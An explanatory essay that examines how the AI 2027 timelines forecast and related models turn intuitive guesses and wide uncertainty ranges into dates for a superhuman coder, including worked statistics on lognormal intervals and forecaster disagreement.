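# Intuitive Guesses and Wide Uncertainty Ranges in AI Timeline Forecasts

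## How an AI timeline model works and where guesses enter it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. Some forecasters survey experts. Others extend trends in AI companies' revenue, the computing power used for training, or AI scores on a test. More elaborate forecasts use a model. The forecaster splits the progress needed to reach the target into parts, assigns a number to each part, and has a computer combine the numbers into a date.

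Data settle only some of these numbers. For example, nobody has yet observed how long developers will need to get from an AI that can write software from clear instructions to one that can work from vague ones. A forecaster has to choose that number by judgement, which makes it an intuitive guess, and another person weighing the same facts may well choose differently. The timelines forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* is a good example of how such guesses are used because it includes its inputs, their ranges and, for most of them, reasons.

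### The forecast and its target

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes how the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues, including Scott Alexander, thought the next few years might go. AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and far more capable systems follow. The scenario spread quickly, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) still called it "viral". It drew interest partly because many readers thought a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that he did not expect the team to "get as lucky as last time". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people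 at most mental work, within five years.

The date is based on a separate technical document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a leading AI company would develop a "superhuman coder" for its own use. Eli Lifland is part of the AI Futures Project. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, the research nonprofit whose measurements the forecast relies on. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own numbers.

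The target has an exact definition. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition excludes deciding which experiments to run. The forecast assumes no great catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption.

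### Medians, intervals and simulations

A point estimate is a single value for an unknown quantity. Forecasters who are unsure instead use a distribution, which spreads probability over many possible values, and summarise it with a median, mean or mode. Suppose five engineers guess how many days a repair will take and answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 35. The median is the middle answer, 4 days. The mean is the total divided by five, which is 10 days, because one very long answer pulls it up. Waiting times for AI milestones are lopsided in the same way, since they cannot be negative but might be very long. The mode, which is the single most likely year, therefore tends to come earlier than the median. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

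An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Lifland estimated that one step, learning to handle large codebases, would take 3 months, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. He saw a 10% chance that it would take less than about two weeks and a 10% chance that it would take more than a year and a half. The document labels these ranges "80% CI", short for confidence interval, but they are statements of belief, whereas a confidence interval is calculated from a sample by a fixed rule. One can check such beliefs only in bulk, by collecting a hundred of a forecaster's intervals and counting whether about eighty contain the true value.

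Monte Carlo simulation is the method for combining uncertain inputs. If a job has two steps, each equally likely to take any whole number of weeks from one to six, you can simulate it by rolling two dice, recording the total and repeating this several thousand times. The median total is 7 weeks, and about one run in twelve gives 11 weeks or more. This example can be worked out on paper, but with a dozen inputs, some of them correlated and with differently shaped distributions, it is more practical to have a computer draw a value for each input, calculate the date and repeat. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations to compare versions of the model and warned that differences of a month or two between medians meant little. More runs make the calculation more precise, but they have no bearing on whether the distributions chosen for the inputs are right.

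### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one, which they call time-horizon extension, uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then has AIs attempt them. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

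The forecaster then has to estimate the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put it at 10 years [1 month, 1,200 years], partly because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work. Jurkovic put it at about a month and a half [16 hours, 4,000 hours]. Both figures count working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Starting from 15 minutes, reaching Lifland's horizon takes a little over sixteen doublings (a factor of 80,000), and reaching Jurkovic's takes about ten. The forecasters set the time per doubling at 4.5 months [2.5, 9]. Multiplying the doublings by 4.5 months gives 73 months from March 2025 for Lifland, or spring 2031, and 45 months for Jurkovic, or the end of 2028.

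The simulation gives earlier dates, largely because of two assumptions about acceleration. The first is that growth may be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland's sixteen doublings would then take about 37 months instead of 73. He gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, steady doubling 45% and a gradual slowdown 10%; Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. The second assumption is that AI will speed up AI research before the target arrives. The forecasters also made two smaller adjustments, adding 4 months [0.5, 30] for making the system fast and cheap enough and subtracting 1.2 months [0.25, 6] because companies have better models in-house than they have released. Lifland's median was August 2027.

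### Adding gaps to a benchmark

The more detailed model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, which are scored on a continuous scale. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in the spring of 2025 scored roughly 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could reach. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past high scores, and it crossed 1.5 during 2026. The forecasters then chose their own intervals around that result, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

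An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall well short of a superhuman coder. The forecasters listed the missing capabilities as a series of milestones, each including all the earlier ones, and estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The table lists these gaps, and two of the FutureSearch forecasters supplied the figures in its last column.

| Gap | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
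|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month | 18 [2, 144] | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 [0.5, 18] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 [0.8, 45] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
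| Specialisation | The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 [1, 48] | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 [1, 30] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |

*Months of AI progress at the 2024 pace: median and 80% interval.*

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months, Jurkovic's to 33 and FutureSearch's to 75. In each run, the simulation draws a length for every gap and adds them up. The median total is somewhat higher than those sums because the distributions have long upper tails. The draws are positively correlated, on the reasoning that if one ability proves hard to build, the others probably will too.

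The total is in months at the 2024 pace, so the model has to convert it into calendar time. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5 [2.5, 40], and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 [2, 20]. In the simulation, the pace climbs towards that multiple as the AI crosses more of the total gap. An error in the code made it climb too fast, which changed the median by about nine months, according to a December 2025 correction. The forecasters also made two assumptions that slow progress. They halved the growth of computing power from 2029, because they thought companies could not keep raising their spending at the same rate, and they slowed the contribution of human researchers from about 2028.

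### Which inputs rest on data

Few of these inputs are measurements. The 15-minute horizon and the RE-Bench score are, but even these involve some judgement. A time horizon depends on which people METR timed, and Lifland noted that they were competent but not always experts in the task.

Other inputs, such as the doubling time, combine data with judgement. METR's full series, from 2019 to 2025, gives about 7 months per doubling. The few points from 2024 onward give 3.5 months, and a different coding test, SWE-bench Verified, gives 2.5. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months [2.5, 9] without a formula, weighing the longer series, which is more robust, against the recent points, which may be more informative about the near future. Another forecaster could choose 6 months, and both estimates would be consistent with the data. The date of RE-Bench saturation and the cost-and-speed gap also combine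 data with judgement. The forecasters based the gap on the falling price of running AI models.

The remaining inputs are guesses. The clearest example is the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is about eighty times Jurkovic's, though they worked on the same document from the same evidence. The 45% chance of superexponential growth, the rule that each doubling then takes 10% less time, and the 8.5-fold speedup are also guesses. So are most of the gaps, which the document describes as "estimated much less rigorously" than time horizon and cost. No data could exist for the gap called "other", because it stands for difficulties that the forecasters had not thought of. The time-horizon gap is calculated from a required length and a doubling time, but the forecasters arrived at that doubling time, [0.5, 18] months, by combining three adjustments intuitively.

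The forecast uses measurements to establish where AI stood in early 2025, but relies on judgement for where the target lies and most of the distance to it.

### The results

Each forecaster ran the models with their own inputs, then gave an all-things-considered forecast that also accounted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

| Superhuman coder: median year (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
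|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Time-horizon extension, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

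The intervals are very wide. Lifland's April range for the benchmarks-and-gaps model included both a superhuman coder by the end of that year and none by 2050. Forecasters who used the same model had medians up to five years apart. FutureSearch, which estimated much longer gaps for feedback, complexity and the unforeseen, had the latest median. All three forecasters gave a final median later than any of their April model results. Lifland later explained that he had expected the model to contain mistakes and limitations he did not know of.

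The May revision followed criticism from a reader, Peter Johnson, and moved Lifland's medians by 18 months for time-horizon extension and 15 months for benchmarks-and-gaps. The largest single change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 and 8 months respectively. These shifts came from changes to the model's structure, not from new measurements of AI ability.

### The models that followed

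The forecasters replaced their model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts an "automated coder", an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and models more fully how computing power, human labour and AI assistance drive progress. The change pushed the median for full coding automation back by three to five years, more through better modelling than through new evidence. With Lifland's inputs the model gave late 2030, which he adjusted to mid-2032. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a move from 2027 to the early 2030s, though the forecasters' medians were already somewhat later than 2027 when they published the scenario. Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's shifted by a similar amount, according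 to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two further ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Their medians, with 10th and 90th percentiles, were November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) for Kokotajlo, January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) for Lifland.

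In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given a probability below 4% to an acceleration that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a forecast for a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development; Lifland's median had been about 2030. Because the automated coder comes before the superhuman AI researcher in their model, the August medians of 2029 and 2030 for the automated coder were out of date in less than three months.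 The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

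## How forecasters arrived at the gap lengths

The forecasters calculated the time-horizon gap from inputs that included guesses. For the other six gaps, they chose a length directly and gave their reasons in an appendix, in anywhere from one line to several paragraphs. They extended measured trends where they could. Elsewhere they reasoned by analogy with a similar task, multiplied rough factors or wrote down what felt right. For the last gap, they just allowed some extra time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the timelines forecast came late in the project and mainly explained the team's reasoning.

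For each gap, Lifland and Jurkovic chose a low end and a high end, and the model fits a lognormal distribution to them. This sets the median at the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product, so a range of 0.5 to 18 months has a median of √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months. If a forecaster feels less sure and lowers the bottom of that range to 0.25 months, the median drops to about 2.1 months, even though the forecaster has learned nothing to suggest a shorter gap.

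### Engineering complexity

This gap runs from projects in files of up to 20,000 lines to projects in files of more than 500,000. Lifland started from METR's tasks, in which, by a very rough analysis, the amount of code grows in proportion to the time the tasks take people. He therefore applied METR's doubling times to code as well. Crossing the gap doubles the lines the AI must change and multiplies the lines in the surrounding files by 25. Lifland thought the changed lines mattered more for difficulty, so he counted the gap as a fourfold increase, or two doublings.

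Time horizons were doubling about every four months in 2025. Lifland assumed they would double every three months by the time AI reaches this step, so two doublings would take six months. He then cut this to three months, because code size would double faster if tasks were not also getting harder in other ways. He divided and multiplied by six to get his range, 3 months [0.5, 18], and wrote that it "roughly matches my intuitions". Jurkovic gave the same figures and reasoning.

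The estimate starts from a measured trend but depends heavily on judgement, most of all on Lifland's decision to give the 25-fold increase so little weight. If Lifland had counted it in full, it would have come to 4.6 doublings, and the same steps would have given about 7 months.

The FutureSearch forecasters estimated 11 months. With so few data points, they thought it aggressive to assume that AI would learn to handle ten times as much code in four months. An AI might have to understand a million lines to make the right change, and they did not know how much harder it is to find and fix a bug in a large project than to write a new project. If training requires artificial examples of this complexity, generating them could be very hard. They also referred to a requirement of 100,000 lines, as did Lifland in his reasons for the parallel-projects gap, but the published milestone is 500,000.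 The forecasters seem to have made some of these estimates for an easier target and kept them when the milestone changed.

A computational physicist who published a long critique of the model in June 2025 pointed out a different inconsistency. Lifland assumed a three-month doubling time for this step, but elsewhere in the model the median doubling time has already fallen to three months when AI saturates RE-Bench, at a time horizon of about 2.5 hours. In the runs with superexponential growth, it keeps falling as the horizon grows to a month. The critic put it at 1.2 months by then, and counting six doublings from 2.5 hours to a 160-hour working month gives 1.6 months. With either figure, Lifland's method gives a gap of one to two months instead of three. The objection is sound for those runs, but the reduction is small compared with a range that extends to 18 months.

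### Cost and speed

The forecasters had some of their best data for the cost-and-speed gap. They had to estimate how long an AI that already does the work at human cost and speed would take to match the superhuman coder, which works 30 times as fast and in 30 times the numbers.

Lifland began with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50 overall and 200 for trends starting in 2024. Lifland expected the cost of using agents to fall faster, because agents can also learn to finish a task with fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and that users pay for. On RE-Bench the cost had fallen tenfold in four months, though he discounted this as unusually fast. He settled on a fall of 10-fold to 10,000-fold a year. At those rates, a 30-fold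 reduction takes between 0.35 and 1.5 years.

From there Lifland widened the range twice, first to 0.2–3 years because he was unsure how cost translates into speed, and then "for good measure" to 0.1–4 years, which he entered as 1 to 48 months. The median rose from 8.7 to 9.3 months after the first widening, then fell to 6.9 months after the second. He was trying to express more uncertainty, but the second widening cut the median by a quarter because it halved the low end and raised the high end by only a third.

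In December 2025 he corrected his reasoning. He had calculated cost and speed, but the definition is based on speed and copies. If doubling an agent's speed is equivalent to having four times as many agents, 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies amount to 30² × 30 = 27,000 times the labour. This takes about 0.7 years on the RE-Bench trend and 1.9 years on Epoch's data. Both are longer than the 6.9 months in the model but well within his range.

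Jurkovic's median was 6 months. He largely agreed with Lifland and added price comparisons of his own. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost 100 to 200 times less per token than GPT-4 had about a year and a half earlier, with similar scores. He rounded this to a tenfold fall each year. He expected the first superhuman coders to need a 10- to 100-fold price cut, which would take one to two years at that rate. This is longer than his median, but he also thought developers might keep their models cheap from the start.

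FutureSearch estimated a gap of 13.5 months after working through several cases. If AI needs only a 30-fold fall in cost, at 50-fold a year, the gap is about 10.5 months. If it needs the full 30 × 30 = 900-fold improvement, at 10-fold a year, the gap is about three years. An AI that starts out five times as fast as a person would need a little over two years. The three forecasters all used price trends, but their estimates differed by a factor of two because each had to decide which trend would continue and how much the AI would have to improve.

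### Feedback loops

The paper *RE-Bench* introduced a test that lets an AI check its own work. It compared AIs with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. It scored the AIs by best-of-K, in which the AI makes several attempts and a scoring program picks the best. Most real projects have no such program, and the feedback-loops gap is the time AI needs to learn to work without one.

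Lifland's intuition was that an AI able to do long, difficult projects would find vague ones only a little harder. Against this, he had often been surprised by how quickly AI improved on easily checked tasks and had seen less benefit in real work than he would have expected. Perhaps AIs were improving by trying many things and seeing what worked, which is of little use when nothing signals success. To turn these thoughts into months, he multiplied three guesses:

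- Taking best-of-K away sets an AI back by 1 to 18 months.
- This is only 5–50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10.
- Large coding projects already involve a lot of poor feedback, so the earlier milestones would have covered 50–90% of the distance. He multiplied by 10–50% for the remainder.

He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, for an estimate and got a range of roughly 0.8 to 45 months. He thought this seemed about right and used it, which gives a median of 6 months.

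One way to check the answer is to multiply the three low ends, which gives 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 months, and the three high ends, which gives 18 × 10 × 0.5 = 90 months. If the three factors are independent, that range is too wide for an 80% interval, because the product only reaches 0.2 or 90 when all three are extreme in the same direction.

A better check treats each range as the 80% interval of a lognormal distribution. The median of the product is then the product of the medians, √18 × √20 × √0.05 = 4.2 months. The ends of each range differ from its median by a factor of 4.2 for the setback and 2.2 for each of the other two. The logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of these factors, which makes the combined factor 6.3. Dividing and multiplying 4.2 by 6.3 gives a range of about 0.7 to 27 months.

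The result nearly matches the low end of the chatbot's range but falls far short of the high end because of an error in Lifland's multiplier. If removing best-of-K covers 5% of the distance, the whole distance is 20 times as long, not 10. With a multiplier of 2 to 20, the calculation reproduces the chatbot's range exactly.

| Method | Low end (months) | Median (months) | High end (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
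| Multiplying the ends, multiplier 2–10 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 90 |
| Independent lognormals, multiplier 2–10 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 27 |
| Independent lognormals, multiplier 2–20 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 45 |
| Figures in the forecast | 0.8 | 6 | 45 |

o3-mini probably calculated correctly from the percentages, but the inputs are weak. Changing one bound from 10 to 20 adds almost two months to the median and 18 months to the high end, and that bound depends entirely on whether 5% was a sensible guess. The calculation also assumes that the three factors are independent. If removing best-of-K takes as much as 18 months, it probably covers a large share of the distance, so the multiplier should be small and the true range narrower. Lifland also realised afterwards that he should have estimated all three factors for a version of RE-Bench with much longer tasks and more code, but the forecast still contains the original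 answer.

Jurkovic gave 3 months [0.5, 18] and called it "mostly an intuitive guess". He thought that best-of-K was worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and made up about a third of the gap, which implies 12 to 24 months in total. Long projects would already have covered half of that, leaving 6 to 12 months. He then tried an analogy with what METR calls messy tasks, which resemble real work more closely. AIs reached a given success rate on messy tasks later than on tidy ones, by about 7 months for tasks of over an hour and about 15 months for shorter tasks. All these figures are higher than his median. He explained that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others, so he set a very low bottom end, and the geometric mean of 0.5 and 18 is 3.

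FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months without a calculation. Its forecasters noted that on RE-Bench, AI agents had used the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts had used it 3.4 times. They expected AI to have largely closed that difference by this stage. They worried more that vague work means balancing the wishes of dozens of people, who change their minds and seldom spell out what they want. An AI would need a good memory and an understanding of the organisation's goals.

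### The small gaps and the unforeseen

The forecasters explained the remaining gaps much more briefly. For parallel projects, Lifland gave 1.4 months, arguing that an AI able to do very long tasks in large codebases already has most of the necessary skills. FutureSearch gave 2 months for similar reasons. Jurkovic gave 1.2 months without stating a reason.

For specialisation, the only reason Lifland gave was "Feels a little harder than parallel projects." He estimated 1.7 months, higher than his estimate for parallel projects. Jurkovic gave 0.4 months, by analogy with fine-tuning, in which a company further trains an existing model on examples of a particular job. He thought this already worked well for companies' internal tasks. FutureSearch gave 2.4 months and expected general improvements in AI to help significantly.

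Intuition alone is weak support for a number, but these two gaps contribute only about 3 of Lifland's 24.5 months. Tripling both would add less time than doubling the cost-and-speed gap.

The gap for everything else is larger. Lifland gave 5.5 months, Jurkovic 3 and FutureSearch 14.7. Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain their figures. The explanation printed for FutureSearch's figure repeats part of its argument about feedback loops word for word, apparently by mistake. This gap makes up 18% to 24% of each forecaster's total, so those who expected the known difficulties to take longer also left more time for the unknown ones.

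None of the forecasters cited a record of how much earlier lists of missing abilities had left out, which would be the natural evidence for this number. An early reader of the forecast thought such a record would look bad, because people had kept discovering new gaps once AI had crossed the ones on their list. The reader argued that the new list already left out the ability to come up with original ideas. Lifland replied that a coder does not need much originality and that AIs already have some. He agreed that the history deserved attention, since people had once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

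Lifland's separate allowance for mistakes in the model itself has held up better. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he wrote that he was glad he had included it because his adjusted median had come to look more accurate than the model's. He made a smaller adjustment to the newer model because the team had tested it more thoroughly.

### How far apart the forecasters were

The six medians add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 24.5 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. The table shows how their disagreement varies with the kind of reason behind each gap.

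| Gap | Main basis of the estimates | Highest median ÷ lowest | FutureSearch minus Lifland (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity | Data trend, heavily adjusted | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Feedback loops | Analogy and rough multiplication | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Parallel projects | Judgement that the skills overlap | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Specialisation | Feeling, analogy with fine-tuning | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Cost and speed | Data trend | 2.3 | 6.6 |
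| Other gaps | Allowance for the unforeseen | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| All six | | 3.7 | 37.4 |

More than half of the difference between FutureSearch and Lifland comes from feedback loops and the unforeseen, where the forecasters had little data. They also disagreed about engineering complexity despite having data on it, but price trends kept their cost-and-speed medians within a factor of about two.

The FutureSearch group included Tom Liptay, its director of forecasting, along with a mathematician, a physicist and a policy researcher. Several of them had strong records in forecasting competitions. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) gave reasons for expecting slower progress. Experiments in AI research can take weeks or months to produce results, and human researchers rely on extensive knowledge of their organisation and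 colleagues that an AI would have to acquire. The three also expected companies to put consumer revenue ahead of building AI for their own use, and governments to intervene, but the gap lengths do not account for these two factors.

The forecasters read the same papers, but their totals differ nearly fourfold, so the papers do not settle the question. Each total is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and much of the difference comes from what the forecasters already believed about how hard AI research is. FutureSearch's answers support this, because it gave the highest median for all six gaps. If the six judgements were unrelated, another forecaster would probably have given the highest median at least once. The similarity between Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Jurkovic adopted Lifland's engineering estimate and most of his reasoning on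 cost.

The ranges allow for this disagreement. Every FutureSearch median lies inside Lifland's 80% interval for the same gap, and every Lifland median lies inside FutureSearch's. Whether the intervals are wide enough to contain the true gap lengths has to be judged from the track record of such judgements.

FutureSearch's medians do not follow the rule that the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. The range for feedback loops, 1.7 to 58 months, has a geometric mean of 9.9, but the listed median is 18.3, perhaps because it combines two people's answers. If the simulation builds its distributions from the ends of the ranges, as Lifland and Jurkovic describe, the six FutureSearch medians in the simulation would add up to about 46 months instead of 62. This would reduce the ratio of the highest total to the lowest to a little under three.

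### Whether anyone can check the guesses

The physicist who criticised the engineering estimate also objected more broadly that the gaps are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody has a good way to validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had addressed this in a footnote. Each gap ends at a milestone that someone could measure, such as an AI completing month-long projects in a very large codebase 80% of the time, so a gap length is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. They conceded that no existing test could settle it, since AI would have saturated all the relevant ones by then, but thought it plausible that people would create new ones.

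The footnote shows that the guesses have a definite meaning, but it is less help in judging their accuracy now, because a test can show how long a gap took only after AI has crossed it. Measurement also depends on AI crossing the gaps in the listed order. If an AI learns to cope with vague instructions before it can handle large codebases, the feedback-loops gap has no clear beginning. The lengths are also in months at the 2024 pace, so an observer would first have to estimate how much progress had sped up since then.

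A sharper dispute concerned RE-Bench saturation, the starting point for all the gaps. To fit an S-shaped curve to the AI scores, the forecasters had to assume a ceiling where it would level off. They chose about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the saturation date by around half a year. The critic fitted the curve without fixing a ceiling, and the result implied that AI scores had almost levelled off already and would never reach the saturation score of 1.5. He did not believe this result, but used it to show that the early part of an S-curve gives very little information about its ceiling.

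Lifland replied that it made no sense to give weight to a ceiling of about 0.5 when the test's own reference solutions score 1.0 and better solutions are probably possible. He thought a guessed ceiling was better than no fit. His answer about the ceiling is fair, but the date still depends on a guess.

The critic then found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve. The code takes the saturation date from the interval each forecaster chose. Lifland and Jurkovic had printed these intervals in a table, but they had also devoted several paragraphs and a graph to the curve, and the critic thought readers would assume the model used it. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear, but he defended the adjustment, saying he strongly favoured letting forecasters modify a quantitative fit by intuition.

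A fitted curve can miss things that a forecaster knows, but readers can judge an adjustment only if they see the reason for it. The only reason the document gives is that METR had reported no new top scores in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve was probably a little too fast. That should make the date later, and Lifland's interval does extend to January 2031. Jurkovic's interval runs from August 2025 to November 2026, which is earlier at both ends than the curve's range of about early 2026 to early 2027, so his adjustment went in the opposite direction to the stated reason. Lifland later accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon results.

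### Davidson's compute gap

Forecasters had relied on a guessed gap before. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. His answer depends on how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) the more capable AI needs. Nobody had built either AI, so Davidson had to guess, and he chose a factor of 10,000. He reasoned partly by analogy. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, which could mean the gap is only about tenfold. But computers are so much better at some tasks than at others that they might automate a fifth of the work long before the rest. With his settings, the model predicted full automation around 2040,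 and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a Monte Carlo median of 2045, with 3.6 years between 20% and full automation.

Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the new data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In one later reworking, raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and adding an estimate that the AIs of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks moved it to late 2028. For the remaining gap, the reworking kept Davidson's wider guess that going from 1% to full automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. The forecast moved more than a decade earlier while the guessed gap stayed the same, because faster growth shortens the time needed to cross a gap but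 gives no information about its size.

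## What a wide interval does inside a model

To draw a random value from a range such as 0.8 to 45 months, a simulation needs a distribution that gives a probability to every possible length. The forecaster usually supplies only the two ends, so the modeller's choice of shape determines the rest. With ranges as wide as those in the 2025 forecast, that choice affects the middle of the result as well as its edges.

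### From two numbers to a distribution

Lifland and Jurkovic treated most of the gaps as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. The forecaster is then uncertain by a factor and not by a fixed amount. If the median is 6 months, the gap is as likely to be under 3 months as over 12. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the two ends of an 80% interval are 2.563 standard deviations apart. For an interval from a to b, this gives three formulas:

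- median = √(ab)
- σ = ln(b/a) ÷ 2.563
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, which measures how wide the range is.

Lifland's feedback-loops range of 0.8 to 45 months has a median of 6 months. The ends differ by a factor of 56, whose logarithm is 4.03, so σ is 1.57. The mean is then 6 × 3.44, or about 21 months. Only about 22% of draws exceed the mean, but one in twenty exceeds 80 months.

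The mode of a lognormal is the median multiplied by exp(−σ²), so the mode here is half a month. That is below the bottom of Lifland's interval, as it would be for any lognormal with σ above 1.28. His "best guess" for this gap could therefore be two weeks, six months or 21 months, depending on whether he meant the mode, the median or the mean.

The mean also depends heavily on the percentage attached to the range. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician O'Hagan (2019) tested how seriously people take such percentages by asking participants in his training courses how long a taxi journey might take when a map service estimated 33 minutes. He randomly assigned some to start with a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others to start with a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. This one small experiment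 suggests that people asked for a high percentage give a range that feels very likely to be right.

If Lifland's 0.8 to 45 months was really a 95% range, σ would fall to 1.03 and the mean to about 10 months. If the true value fell inside such ranges only 60% of the time, σ would be 2.4 and the mean over 100 months. The median would be 6 months in both cases. The second case is a real possibility because people's intervals are often too narrow.

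### Widening a range moves its centre

Lifland widened his cost-and-speed range twice and ended with a lower median than he started with. The table adds the means.

| Cost-and-speed range | In months | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From price trends, 0.35–1.5 years | 4.2–18 | 8.7 | 10 |
| First widening, 0.2–3 years | 2.4–36 | 9.3 | 16 |
| Second widening, 0.1–4 years | 1.2–48 | 7.6 | 21 |
| As entered in the model | 1–48 | 6.9 | 22 |

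The second widening lowered the median but raised the mean from about 16 months to 21. Rounding the low end from 1.2 months to 1 took most of another month off the median. The extra caution therefore made the forecast earlier if a reader looks at the median and later if they look at the mean. Lifland's headline figure was a median date, so widening the range for safety shortened this gap's contribution to it.

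Lowering the low end from 2.4 months to 1.2 is a change of only about five weeks, but it affects the median exactly as much as cutting the high end from 36 months to 18. To widen a range without moving its median, a forecaster has to divide the low end and multiply the high end by the same factor. Halving 2.4 months and doubling 36 months gives a range of 1.2 to 72 months, which keeps the median at 9.3 months but doubles the mean to 33 months.

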